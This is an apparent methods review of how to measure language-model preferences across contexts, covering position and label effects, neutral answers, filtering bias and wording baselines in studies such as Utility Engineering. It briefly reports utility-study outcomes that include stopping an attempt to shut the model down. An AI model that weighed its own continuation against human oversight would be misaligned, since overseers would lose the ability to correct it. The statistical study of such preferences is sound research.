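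She can test the suspicion by asking people to estimate from each prompt, say, how long the bug would take to fix. If their estimates differ between wordings, she can add "this will take about five minutes" to every prompt and repeat the calls. If the gap in the model's responses closes, the model was probably responding to a difference in meaning. If the gap remains, it looks more like arbitrary sensitivity to phrasing, though the prompts might still differ in some way she hasn't thought of.

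She also should not remove a wording only because its result is inconvenient. Removing the 0.72 would lower the mean for the birthday cards from 0.40 to 0.32 and widen the gap between contexts from 0.34 to 0.42. Anyone who reads an outlier closely enough will probably find some fault with it, and the prompts that gave the expected result may have similar faults that nobody looked for. If she rechecks the prompts' meaning, she should have people check all ten without seeing the model's choices, and she should report the gap with and without any prompts they reject.

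## Counterbalancing the order of options

In a pairwise choice, one option has to come before the other. Many language models favour the first or the second option, sometimes so strongly that the content hardly matters. Counterbalancing addresses this bias by presenting each pair in both orders equally often. Researchers usually average the results over the two orders, but this can hide differences that matter when comparing contexts.

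### Two orders, two numbers

Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model picks option x when x comes first, and $p_2$ the probability that it picks x when x comes second. Then

$$\text{balanced preference} = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$$

Across both orders, the model picks the first-listed option with a probability of 0.5 plus the position effect, so a positive effect favours the first-listed option and a negative one favours the second.

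In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to pick the stronger of two job candidates, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and gave each name to each résumé equally often. With résumés from the second-best of four quality levels, the model picked the woman 41% of the time when she came first and 94% of the time when she came second. A researcher who always listed the woman first would have concluded that the model favoured men. The balanced preference for the woman is 0.67, and the position effect is −0.27.

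However, the average loses information. A model that chooses at random has $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, while a model that always picks the first option has $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$. Both have a balanced preference of 0.5. The model that chooses at random may be indifferent, but the other could have a preference that the order overrides. Researchers should therefore report $p_1$ and $p_2$ as well as their average.

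### How position can imitate a preference reversal

Position effects distort results most when they differ between contexts. Suppose a model is indifferent between the bug and the poem, but picks the first option 90% of the time in the programming session and only 10% of the time in the birthday-card session.

| Context | Bug first | Bug second | Balanced preference | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
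| Programming session | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Birthday cards | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

If the bug always comes first, the researcher sees only the first column of figures, which looks like a dramatic reversal of preference. Making more calls would increase her confidence in this apparent reversal, as would testing paraphrases that all kept the same order. Presenting both orders in each context removes it.

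She has to balance the orders within each context, not just over the whole experiment. In the earlier example, the bug was Option A in the programming session and Option B in the card session, so each order made up half of the trials, yet position alone produced the gap. Similar reasoning applies to wordings. The software guide *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* has users send forward and reversed versions of every pair with several prompt templates, since a template that works well for one model may produce a strong position effect in another.

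Exact balancing also gives a more precise estimate than choosing the order at random for each call. With 20 calls to the indifferent model above, the standard error of the balanced preference is 0.07 if each order is used for ten calls and 0.11 if the order is random.

Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (2026), an independent study by Daniel Alonso, suggests that position effects change with context. Alonso asked 42 models to choose between pairs of words such as "sweet" and "bitter", ten times in each order, without giving a purpose for the choice. The models picked the first word 67.5% of the time when the prompt contained only the question, and about 53% of the time when a sentence of context came before it. Alonso wrote most of these sentences to hint at one of the words, for example by mentioning a turtle before "fast or slow", so the position effect probably shrank because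 the choices became more one-sided.

The direction of a model's position effect can also vary between tasks. In Alonso's study, GPT-5.4 picked the second word about 65% of the time. But LechMazur (2026), who runs a benchmark for position bias, gives an example in which GPT-5.4 picks the first of two stories in both orders. This is a single pair of stories, but it shows that a researcher can't measure a model's position effect in one task and subtract it in another.

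### When balancing is not enough

Averaging works perfectly in the reversal example because the model is indifferent. If the model has a preference, a strong position effect pulls the average towards 0.5. Suppose the bug's score is 1 log-odds unit higher than the poem's in both contexts. Position has no effect in the programming session, but in the card session coming first adds 3 to an option's lead and coming second subtracts 3.

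| Context | Bug first | Bug second | Average probability | Average log-odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming session | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Birthday cards | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The balanced preference falls from 0.73 to 0.55 even though the model favours the bug equally in both contexts. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the right result, provided that position adds a constant amount on that scale. The researcher also needs many calls, or probabilities read directly from the model, because the log-odds are infinite when every answer is the same.

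A strong preference can hide a position effect in the same way. If the balanced preference is 0.95, the position effect can't be larger than 0.05. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) makes a related point about multiple-choice exams, where a model that knows nearly all the answers has few chances to show a bias. A pair with an obvious winner is therefore a poor test of whether order matters.

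### Position and label

In the prompts that Mazeika and colleagues used, Option A comes first. A model that always answers "A" may favour the first position or the letter itself. Swapping the two descriptions can't show which, because the first description is always labelled A. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino write in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025) that earlier researchers studying multiple-choice questions attributed most of the inconsistency to the letters.

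A researcher can separate the two effects by changing the labels and the order independently. This takes four prompts, two of which list Option B above Option A. The table gives invented probabilities of choosing the bug.

| | Bug labelled A | Bug labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Bug first | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Bug second | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The bug's average is 0.70 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so the position effect, half the difference, is 0.20. Its average is 0.60 with label A and 0.40 with label B, so the label effect is 0.10. The ordinary swap compares only the bug in first place with label A (0.80) and the bug in second place with label B (0.20), so it gives 0.30, the sum of the two effects.

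Another solution is to have no labels. Yin and colleagues asked models to answer with the name of a colour or a candidate, and Alonso had models answer with one of the two words, so a preference for the letter A can't explain either result. But names can have their own effects. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, so the résumé experiments had to swap the names as well as the order.

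### Three or more options

Three options have six possible orders, and four have 24. Yin and colleagues used all of them in their tests with three and four colours. Tamba also runs every order of the answers to each exam question, because a single shuffle mixes the effect of position with differences in content and sampling noise.

Reversing the list doesn't fully counterbalance the order, because the middle option stays in the middle. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose whichever of three plain colours (Eggshell White, Antique White and Ivory) was in the middle. A researcher who tried only one order and its reverse would have concluded that it firmly preferred the colour she had put there. With another set, Llama 3 8B chose the first and last colours equally often and never the middle one. A score that compared only first and last choices would have missed both patterns.

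Testing every possible order soon becomes impractical, since ten options have more than 3.6 million orders. A *Latin square* needs only as many orders as there are options, and puts each option in each position once. For three options, the orders xyz, yzx and zxy form a Latin square. But y directly follows x in two of these orders, and x never directly follows y. This matters if the model judges each option against the one before it. For four options, the Latin square wxzy, xywz, yzxw and zwyx avoids this problem because each option directly follows every other option once.

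### What a flip rate measures

Studies of position often report a *flip rate*, the share of pairs for which the model picks a different option after a swap. If the researcher makes one call in each order, the probability of a flip is

$$p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2$$

The first term is the probability of picking the first option both times, and the second term is the same probability for the second option. A model that always picks the first option flips every time. A model that picks either option with equal probability has no position effect but still flips half the time, so a flip rate of 50% is hard to interpret by itself. Subtracting the second term from the first is more useful because it gives $p_1 - p_2$, twice the position effect.

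In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models as judges of other models' answers. They recorded how often a judge repeated its verdict on an identical prompt, how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and which position the judge favoured. According to Labruna and colleagues' summary, most judges were very stable on identical prompts but varied widely on the other two measures. Sampling noise therefore can't explain most of the changes in verdict after a swap.

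Flips remain common in 2026 models. In results LechMazur published in April, the lowest flip rate was 20%, for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro. But the benchmark counts some cases as unresolved, and MiMo V2 Pro had only 55% coverage, so its low flip rate is less impressive. LechMazur considers ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the cleanest models with solid coverage.

### "Always pick A" as a sign of indifference

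A position effect may mean that the model has no preference and chooses by position, or that it has a preference but position overrides it. The order may also carry information, since people often put the option they favour first. A researcher could test this last possibility by telling the model that she chose the order at random.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects reflect indifference. They found that these effects became rare as models grew, but that even the best models sometimes gave the same letter in both orders. In five randomly chosen pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The researchers suggest that models use the letter to express "no preference" because the test doesn't offer that answer. Averaging over the two orders would then be exactly right, because a model that gives the same letter both times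 gets a choice probability of 0.5.

Their main evidence is that utility models predicted held-out choices much better after this averaging. But the same improvement would occur if position overrode real preferences. No set of scores for the options can reproduce an effect of the order in which they appear, so removing that effect should improve the fit whatever caused it.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and various sums of money. In both orders, it chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car. With $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. Position evidently decides the answer only when the options are close in value. But GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer "A" both times, if the letter or the first position gives an option a small advantage.

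Testing more sums would help to distinguish these explanations. If a model is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and prefers more money to less, it should prefer $3,500 to the car. So if it answered "A" in both orders for every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, it could be indifferent between the car and at most one of those sums. The width of that range would indicate how large a difference in value the position effect can override, or perhaps how badly the model compares cars with money.

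Labruna and colleagues' results fit both the indifference reading and a constant advantage for the first option. Five models answered 7,609 questions in Italian by choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Position had almost no effect when the prompt included a passage containing the right answer. The effect grew steeply as the task became less certain, first when the passage was removed and then when the options were replaced with two irrelevant answers. Shi and colleagues likewise found that order effects depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers. A constant advantage for the first option would produce the same pattern because, as with rewordings, the same shift in score changes close choices far more than lopsided ones.

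### Order effects that depend on quality

Yin and colleagues tried to directly separate tie-breaking from distorted judgement. In their main experiments, three fairly small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) chose between job candidates and between colours for a child's room. They sorted the résumés and colours into four tiers of quality and checked that each model chose higher-tier items significantly more often than items from the next tier down. They then picked two items from each tier, neither of which the model consistently preferred to the other. The experiments therefore concern close choices and can't show how often order matters for typical pairs.

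For colours, they made 50 calls in each order at each temperature. The table shows how often each model chose the first colour at temperature 1, and includes a later test of Claude 4 Sonnet. The colours differed between models.

| Model | Ideal | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
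| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

Every model favoured the first colour in the best tier and the second colour in the worst. The résumés showed the same pattern, and in the lowest tier all three models chose the second candidate almost every time. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a reference point from its training data, then inflate options above it and penalise those below. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the preference for the middle of three options.

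This pattern is some evidence against a fixed placeholder, whose direction should be the same whether the options are good or bad. Mazeika and colleagues found a constant direction, but only in a few pairs per model, and with letters as answers. The pattern also makes the false reversal in the bug-and-poem example more plausible. If a programming session makes both options seem better and a birthday-card session makes both seem worse, the position effect could change direction even though the model still prefers the same option.

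To identify overridden preferences, Yin and colleagues compared choices at two temperatures, with both orders equally common.

| Type of preference | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The model picks the same option in both orders | It picks that option more than half the time |
| Fragile | The order decides | It picks one option more than half the time |
| Indifferent | The order decides | It picks each option half the time |

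They illustrate this with two options worth 5 and 5.1, where coming first adds 0.2. Without noise, whichever option comes first wins, so each wins half the time across the two orders. They then add random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option. The better option now wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Its overall rate is 62.5%, so the preference that the order effect had hidden is now visible.

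In the experiment, order decided at least 98% of the choices at temperature zero in all 12 combinations of model and colour tier. At temperature 1, with 600 calls for each pair, eight of the 12 showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. The strongest was in Llama 3 8B, which chose Hot Pink over Burgundy 65% of the time. Five of 12 résumé pairs also showed a significant preference, the largest at 66%. The reported p-values for colours seem to come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests suit the question better and would reduce the number of significant colour preferences from eight to seven.

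Yin and colleagues conclude that order can make a model choose an option it considers inferior. Their results show that a balanced preference of 0.5 at temperature zero need not mean indifference. But whether a pair is classed as "fragile" or "indifferent" depends partly on the number of calls. In log-odds, a preference is fragile when it is smaller than the position effect and indifferent only when it is exactly zero. With 600 calls, a split of about 54 to 46 is significant, while a split of 52 to 48 would need about 2,400 calls. Given enough calls, nearly all pairs classed as indifferent would probably be reclassified as fragile.

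A small preference may not reflect a judgement of quality. In Alonso's study, models chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 91% of calls after balancing for order, though they had no reason to favour either word. GPT-4o-mini's 56% preference for Gentle Coral over Buttercream Yellow could be a similar habit with words, rather than a judgement about children's rooms that the order distorted.

### Offering a neutral answer

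The most direct way to test whether a model is indifferent between options is to include indifference as a possible answer. Khan and colleagues, whose format experiments also showed large effects of answer order, did this with one of the best-known results from *Utility Engineering*. In that paper, Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to estimate how GPT-4o trades off lives in different countries, and reported that it valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan.

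Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions and three times each, at temperature 1. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle answer in 100% of comparisons, and every country scored exactly 0.50.

So the ranking depends on the absence of a neutral answer. A researcher who reports that GPT-4o values some lives more than others should add that it declines to rank them when a neutral answer is available. The forced choices may still have been meaningful, despite Khan and colleagues' result. If GPT-4o had picked the same position whenever it was indifferent, averaging over both directions would have put every country at 0.50 on the four-point scale too. The remaining differences must come from sampling noise or from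 a tendency to favour some countries. Each country's score rests on 60 ratings, so noise could account for some of the smaller gaps.

A neutral answer also does not prove indifference. "No preference" is the socially expected answer to a question about whose lives matter more, and GPT-4o may have learned to give it regardless of which option it would pick if forced to choose. Khan and colleagues' test is also not a full replication, because they averaged ratings, whereas the original exchange rates came from curves fitted to choices about different numbers of lives. A useful further test would compare ten lives in one country with a thousand in another. If GPT-4o still chose "No preference", that answer would be very weak evidence of how it weighs lives.

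A forced choice measures which way the model leans when it has to pick, while a neutral option measures whether it will report a preference at all. A model could choose "No preference" in both the programming session and the card session, yet lean towards the bug in one and the poem in the other when forced. The context would still have affected its forced choices, but calling this a "preference reversal" would be misleading.

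### Discarding inconsistent answers

Researchers who compare contexts sometimes try to exclude position effects by keeping only the choices that stay the same when the order of the options is swapped. This selects data based on the model's own answers, and the selection can work differently in each context.

Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs, each with a software task and a writing task. In both contexts, the model always picks the software task in 40 pairs, always picks the writing task in 10, and is indifferent in the other 50. The contexts differ only in how the model breaks ties. In the programming session it picks the first option, and in the card session it chooses either option with equal probability. The researcher presents each pair once in each order and drops every pair where the model picks different tasks in the two orders.

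| | Programming session | Birthday cards |
|---|---|---|
| Software choices among all answers | 65% | 65% |
| Pairs discarded | 50 | 25 |
| Software choices among the pairs kept | 80% | 70% |

The filter removes all 50 indifferent pairs in the programming session, but half of them pass by chance in the card session and pull the average towards 50%. This creates a context effect of 10 percentage points even though the preferences are identical in both sessions.

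Counting only the consistent pairs can also hide a real effect. Suppose a third context weakens the model's preferences, so that it always picks software in only 20 pairs, always picks writing in 5, and picks the first option in the other 75. Software's share of all answers drops to 57.5%, but its share among the 25 consistent pairs is still 80%, so the researcher would report no difference from the programming session.

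Even with a single pair and no position effect, filtering exaggerates preferences. If the model picks the bug 60% of the time in each order, it picks the bug in both orders 36% of the time and the poem in both orders 16% of the time, so the bug gets 69% of the consistent answers. If the model picks the bug 60% of the time in one context and 40% in another, filtering changes those figures to 69% and 31%.

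It is safer to keep all the answers and report $p_1$ and $p_2$ for each context. A researcher who also wants a filtered analysis should report how many pairs she dropped in each context, because if she dropped 50 in one and 25 in another, she is no longer comparing the same choices.

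## Comparing contexts against wording and sampling baselines

A researcher can combine the earlier designs by changing the context and checking whether the model's choices shift more than they do when she rewords the prompt or resends it unchanged.

The shift between two wordings includes sampling noise, and the shift between two contexts includes both sampling noise and a wording effect. If these effects are independent, their average squared sizes add. Suppose the average squared shift in log-odds is 0.02 between reruns of one prompt, 0.05 between wordings of one context, and 0.25 between contexts. Wording then contributes 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, and context contributes 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

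This subtraction works only if all three figures use the same statistic and sample size. The rewordings must also represent the range of ways to describe each context, as in the nested design for paraphrases. If they change only a word or two, the wording baseline will be too low and the context effect will look too large.

### Five models in five contexts

Trhlik and colleagues applied this design to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected about 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

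In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on four subjective traits (better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people, a more interesting culture) and two objective ones (more democratic, higher life expectancy). Each model judged all 105 pairs of countries 20 times in each order, for every trait and context. The other experiment used 50 outcomes in the style of *Utility Engineering*, such as receiving $1 million, preventing one death in Europe, or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order, in every context.

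The line above each question sets the context, and the line below the question specifies what the model should write before stating a preference. Trhlik and colleagues list these lines on their project page.

| Context | Line above the question | Start of the line below it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | "Write a comparison" |
| News | "You are writing a news article." | "Write a news article" |
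| Reddit | "You are writing a Reddit post." | "Write a Reddit post arguing your position" |
| School | "You are writing a school essay." | "Write a school essay analysis" |
| Vlog | "You are writing a vlog script." | "Write a vlog script" |

The contexts differ in genre, but only the Reddit prompt also includes an instruction to argue for a position, so an apparent effect of the Reddit genre might come from arguing instead.

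A follow-up experiment partly addresses this problem. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with no reasoning before the answer and the same closing line in every context. They still found significant shifts in 41 of 60 comparisons between contexts, up from 22 with reasoning. Differences in the closing lines therefore can't explain the context effects in general, though they might explain some of what is specific to Reddit.

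### What the significance test detects

The 60 comparisons are the ten pairs of contexts for each of the six traits. For each comparison, Trhlik and colleagues used a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which combines 105 two-by-two tables, one for each pair of countries, into a single result. Each table records how often each country won in each context. Across the five models, 111 of 300 comparisons (37%) were significant at the 5% level. The counts ranged from 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

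Let $a_k$ be the number of times the first-named country in pair $k$ wins in one of the two contexts. Let $E_k$ be the number expected if both contexts had the same choice probability, and $V_k$ the variance of $a_k$ under that assumption. Apart from an optional small correction, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left[\sum_k (a_k - E_k)\right]^2}{\sum_k V_k}$$

The formula adds the deviations before squaring them, so shifts in opposite directions cancel. The result therefore depends on which country in each pair counts as first-named, and Trhlik and colleagues don't specify this when they describe the test.

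Suppose the order is alphabetical, every country wins half its comparisons in one context, and the model makes 20 decisions per pair. In the other context, Australia wins 80% of its comparisons and nothing else changes. Australia comes first in all 14 of its pairs, so the shifts add up and the test gives a p-value of about 0.01. If Indonesia improves by the same amount instead, the test detects no difference, because seven of the other countries come before Indonesia in the alphabet and seven come after it, so its gains cancel exactly.

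The test can therefore miss large context effects, and the 37% may be too low. It also uses only decisions in which the model picked the same country in both orders, which can distort comparisons between contexts. This filter removed about 8% of Claude's decisions in the neutral context and 28% in the Reddit context.

Trhlik and colleagues also used a rank test that avoids both problems. In each of the 20 repeats, they scored every country by its wins minus its losses, counting order-dependent answers as zero, and ranked the countries by score. They then compared each country's 20 ranks in one context with its 20 ranks in another, correcting for the number of tests. In 77% of country-trait combinations, the rank differed between at least two contexts.

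### Which way the countries moved

The country experiment revisits a study by Kerche, Zook and Graham, who concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North (mostly richer countries such as France, Japan and the United States). Trhlik and colleagues measured this bias as the average rank of the eight southern countries minus the average rank of the seven northern ones, where rank 1 is best. A positive gap means the northern countries ranked better on average.

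On subjective traits, the gap varied by 1.9 positions between contexts, averaged over the models. Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the South overall. Relative to its own average, every model moved towards the South in vlog scripts and towards the North in the neutral context. An audit using only the neutral prompt would therefore find more favour for the North than the model usually shows in other contexts.

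On objective traits, the gap varied by only 0.4 positions, partly because of a ceiling effect. The gap can't exceed 7.5, which it reaches when all seven northern countries rank above all eight southern ones. Llama 3.3 70B was at 7.5 in every context, so a further shift towards the North or a reordering within either group would not have changed its gap.

### How much further than a paraphrase

Trhlik and colleagues measured wording and temperature baselines only on Llama 3.3 70B, and only for countries. They reworded the lines above and below the question once for each context, and separately compared five other temperatures with the original setting of 1.0. The table shows the results of the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test.

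| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

About 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance even if nothing had any effect, so the temperature result is about what chance would produce. The wording result isn't much stronger. If the 30 tests were independent and wording had no effect, three or more would be significant about 19% of the time. The more sensitive rank test does detect a wording effect in 8.9% of comparisons, but it detects a context effect in 35.6%.

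Counts of significant results also depend on sample size, so the distance countries move in the rankings is more informative. Rewording moved a country by 0.36 positions on average, and changing the context moved it by 1.03. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that rankings are about three times as stable under rewording. However, the 0.36 is an average over all six traits, while the 1.03 covers only the subjective ones, which move more. If rewording had not moved the objective rankings at all, the average for subjective traits would be 0.54, so the ratio for those traits could be as low as about two.

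The rank correlations support this. The average correlation between the two wordings is 0.980 across the 20 combinations of subjective trait and context. Between contexts it is 0.924, apparently for the same traits. With 15 countries, these correlations correspond to average squared rank shifts of 0.75 and 2.84. Subtracting the wording figure from the context figure leaves about 2.1 for context alone, or nearly three-quarters of the between-context shift. The context effect is substantial, though less dramatic than 37% against 10% suggests.

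Even this estimate depends on a mild paraphrase. "You are writing a news article" became "You are producing a news article", and most of the other changes were similar. Rewording the context lines was the right test, because rewording only the question can't show whether the effect depends on how the prompt introduces the context. But one synonym per context is a very small sample of possible wordings. The new Reddit prompt still asked the model to make its case, so it couldn't separate the effect of Reddit from the effect of arguing. A stronger baseline would include some prompts that describe a forum without naming Reddit and others that ask for a Reddit post without an argument.

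The context effects persisted under the new wording. In the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, 31 of 60 comparisons were significant, compared with 22 under the original wording. In the rank test, 68 of the 90 country-trait combinations shifted under each wording. At the other temperatures, between 25 and 31 comparisons between contexts were significant. These counts show that context matters under both wordings, but not that it has the same effect. The two sets of 68 combinations could differ, or a country that rises in one version could fall in the other.

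### Stable rankings and unstable exchange rates

The overall rankings of the 50 outcomes in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. As with paraphrases, many close comparisons can change even when the correlation is this high. When comparing a single outcome between two contexts, Trhlik and colleagues found a significant difference 21.9% of the time. They also report that 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of contexts, but this figure is harder to interpret because each outcome had ten chances to change.

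Some of the changes affect choices that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a vlog script and for none in the other contexts. For the 14 outcomes about human life, Qwen's rankings in the two contexts that differed most had a correlation of 0.42.

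Trhlik and colleagues call Claude the most context-sensitive model because 33% of its comparisons were significant, compared with 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the average shift in rank was almost the same, at 2.6 positions for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's answers may have been less noisy, which would make shifts of the same size easier to detect.

Exchange rates between outcomes differed across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model in each of the five contexts, set the utility of "no change" to zero, and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. The ratio of human life's utility to money's varied by a factor of 1.89, which they describe as a near doubling of a life's monetary equivalent.

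This figure has no paraphrase or temperature baseline, and it needs one because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. With no context effect and a random error of about 15% in each ratio, the largest would typically be 1.4 times the smallest. An error of 39% would produce the observed factor of 2.47. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to be that large for most outcomes, since each one appeared in 980 choices per context, but nobody has measured how much of the spread comes from wording.

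Fixing the utility of "no change" at zero is also a problem. Suppose a prevented death has a utility of 3 and $1 million has a utility of 1, so the ratio is 3. If a Reddit prompt makes "no change" less attractive by one unit and affects nothing else, the other utilities rise to 4 and 2, and the ratio falls to 2. The model still chooses between the prevented death and the money exactly as before. This may have happened with Mistral, which disliked the status quo much more in the Reddit context, and it would affect every ratio for that context. Ratios are also very unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which may help explain why 5% of Mistral's pairs varied more than 155-fold.

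On the project page, Trhlik and colleagues describe the figure both as a ratio of utilities and as the exponential of a difference between utilities, which adds some uncertainty about how they calculated it. A difference would not depend on the choice of zero.

These ratios also do not directly measure how many lives in one region the model would trade for one in another. The outcomes include only one prevented death per region, unlike those in the original exchange-rate test in *Utility Engineering*, so a utility of 3 against 1 means "three lives for one" only if every additional life adds the same utility.

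The spread was smaller when the model answered without reasoning. Qwen's median factor was 1.36 without reasoning and 2.33 with it. An error of 13% in each ratio could produce a factor of 1.36, so the result without reasoning is weak evidence that context affects exchange rates.

### Changes in who asks, and in how concrete the question is

According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a document describing the testing of a new model) that pairwise preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how. They add that the test covered one model family and a narrow scenario about welfare. Who asks is part of the context, but how they ask may be only wording, so a combined effect would not establish that context changes preferences.

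In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu and colleagues compared models' answers to questions about general principles with their decisions in specific scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and several concrete scenarios for each. To reduce the influence of wording, they asked ten paraphrases of each general question and used the share of answers that favoured a principle as the baseline. They then measured how much this share changed in the scenarios. The average absolute change was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave a neutral answer to most of the general questions.

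The paraphrases make the estimate for the general question more reliable, but Gu and colleagues describe none for the scenarios, so these changes could include effects of a scenario's wording as well as its context. Sampling noise could also be large. If a model favoured a principle half the time in both settings, and each share came from ten independent answers, the two shares would differ by about 0.18 on average by chance. This is nearly half the reported figure, although the noise would be smaller for more one-sided answers.

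For one question about risk, Gemini has an absolute change of 0.312 but a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.000. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only if the two are identical, so these figures can't both describe the same pair of distributions.

Some of the comparisons also change the question. One general question is whether people value attractiveness over financial success in a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and chooses between a very attractive woman and a higher-earning one. A model could answer that most people value attractiveness more and still choose the higher-earning woman as Peter without being inconsistent.

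Comparing two scenarios with each other works better. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the higher earner when it played Kate, whose looks and income matched Peter's. When Gu and colleagues asked for a reason, it cited compatibility and didn't mention gender. This pair of prompts would be a good test of whether gender changes the choice if both characters were tested with several wordings and repeated calls.

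### Are the effects structured?

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that "context effects are structured, not stochastic". They point out that all five models moved towards the South in vlog scripts, and that comparisons involving Reddit produced 39% larger shifts in outcome rankings than other comparisons. Their repeated trials are good evidence that the effects are not just sampling noise. But "structured" could mean only that an effect recurs, or that it follows a rule. An idiosyncratic context effect recurs without following a rule, so it is structured only in the weaker sense.

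Trhlik and colleagues chose news and school as formal contexts and Reddit and vlog as informal ones. Their results for Llama 3.3 70B do not fit a rule that informality moves models towards the South. Under that rule, Reddit should resemble vlog, but the gap on subjective traits was 2.21 for both Reddit and school and only 0.67 for vlog.

Point of view might explain the result better, since only the vlog prompt requires the model to speak in the first person. But vlog is also the only context that involves video and the only one whose text is meant to be spoken, and any feature unique to vlog would fit the result equally well. Five contexts can be divided into two groups in 15 ways, and a researcher who had seen the results could probably think of a plausible feature to explain most of these divisions.

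The clearest outlier also differs between the two experiments. It was vlog in the country experiment and Reddit in the experiment with 50 outcomes. In the outcome experiment, school and vlog had the smallest average shift between them. Similarity in writing style doesn't predict this, because in the reasoning that the models wrote about countries, the vocabulary was most distinctive in vlog scripts and almost the same in the neutral and news contexts.

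Trhlik and colleagues also grouped the countries by the strength of each model's preferences. The groups changed from one context to another and didn't reliably follow language, region or political alignment. The researchers consider this evidence that context changes how a model constructs its preferences, but one would also expect it if many of the effects were idiosyncratic.

### Replicating a context profile

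Checking whether the whole pattern recurs is a stronger test than counting significant shifts. A *context profile* is the set of a model's choice probabilities for the same options in several contexts, such as one column of the earlier table with eight contexts for the bug and the poem. In *profile replication*, the researcher estimates the profile twice, from separate wordings and trials, and correlates the two estimates.

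1. She writes at least four wordings for each context and divides them at random into two halves.
2. For each half, she estimates the log-odds of every choice in every context, with both orders of the options equally common.
3. For each pair of options, she subtracts the average over all contexts. Otherwise, a preference that is the same everywhere would make the two halves agree.
4. She correlates the remaining deviations in one half with those in the other, and repeats the procedure with other random divisions.

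Splitting only the calls is not enough, because both halves would then contain the same wordings. The variances from the earlier paraphrase example show how much this matters. Suppose there are many contexts, each with four wordings and 100 calls per wording.

| | Expected correlation if she divides the calls | Expected correlation if she divides the wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Context and wording both matter | 0.98 | 0.83 |
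| Only wording matters | 0.83 | 0 |

A profile made entirely of wording effects replicates well when each half uses the same wordings and not at all when the wordings differ.

Psychologists have used the same idea to study personality. In a 1994 study, Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright recorded how children at a summer camp behaved in five kinds of situation, including being teased by another child and being warned by an adult. They compared each child's profile on one set of occasions with their profile on another. Many children had stable "if-then" profiles. One child might regularly become aggressive when an adult warned him but not when other children teased him, while another did the opposite. Their average levels of aggression could be the same, so comparing averages would miss this consistent difference.

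Shoda and his co-authors also measured each child's behaviour relative to what was usual in that situation, because a profile can replicate just because nearly everyone reacts that way. A similar adjustment for language models would subtract the average profile of several models from each model's profile. This would shrink the movement towards the South in vlog scripts, which all five models share. Any remaining pattern that replicated would be specific to the model.

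Trhlik and colleagues tested two wordings on Llama 3.3 70B, which provides a very small profile replication. The table shows the gap on subjective traits, where a larger number means the model favours the Global North more.

| Context | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog | 0.67 | 1.00 |

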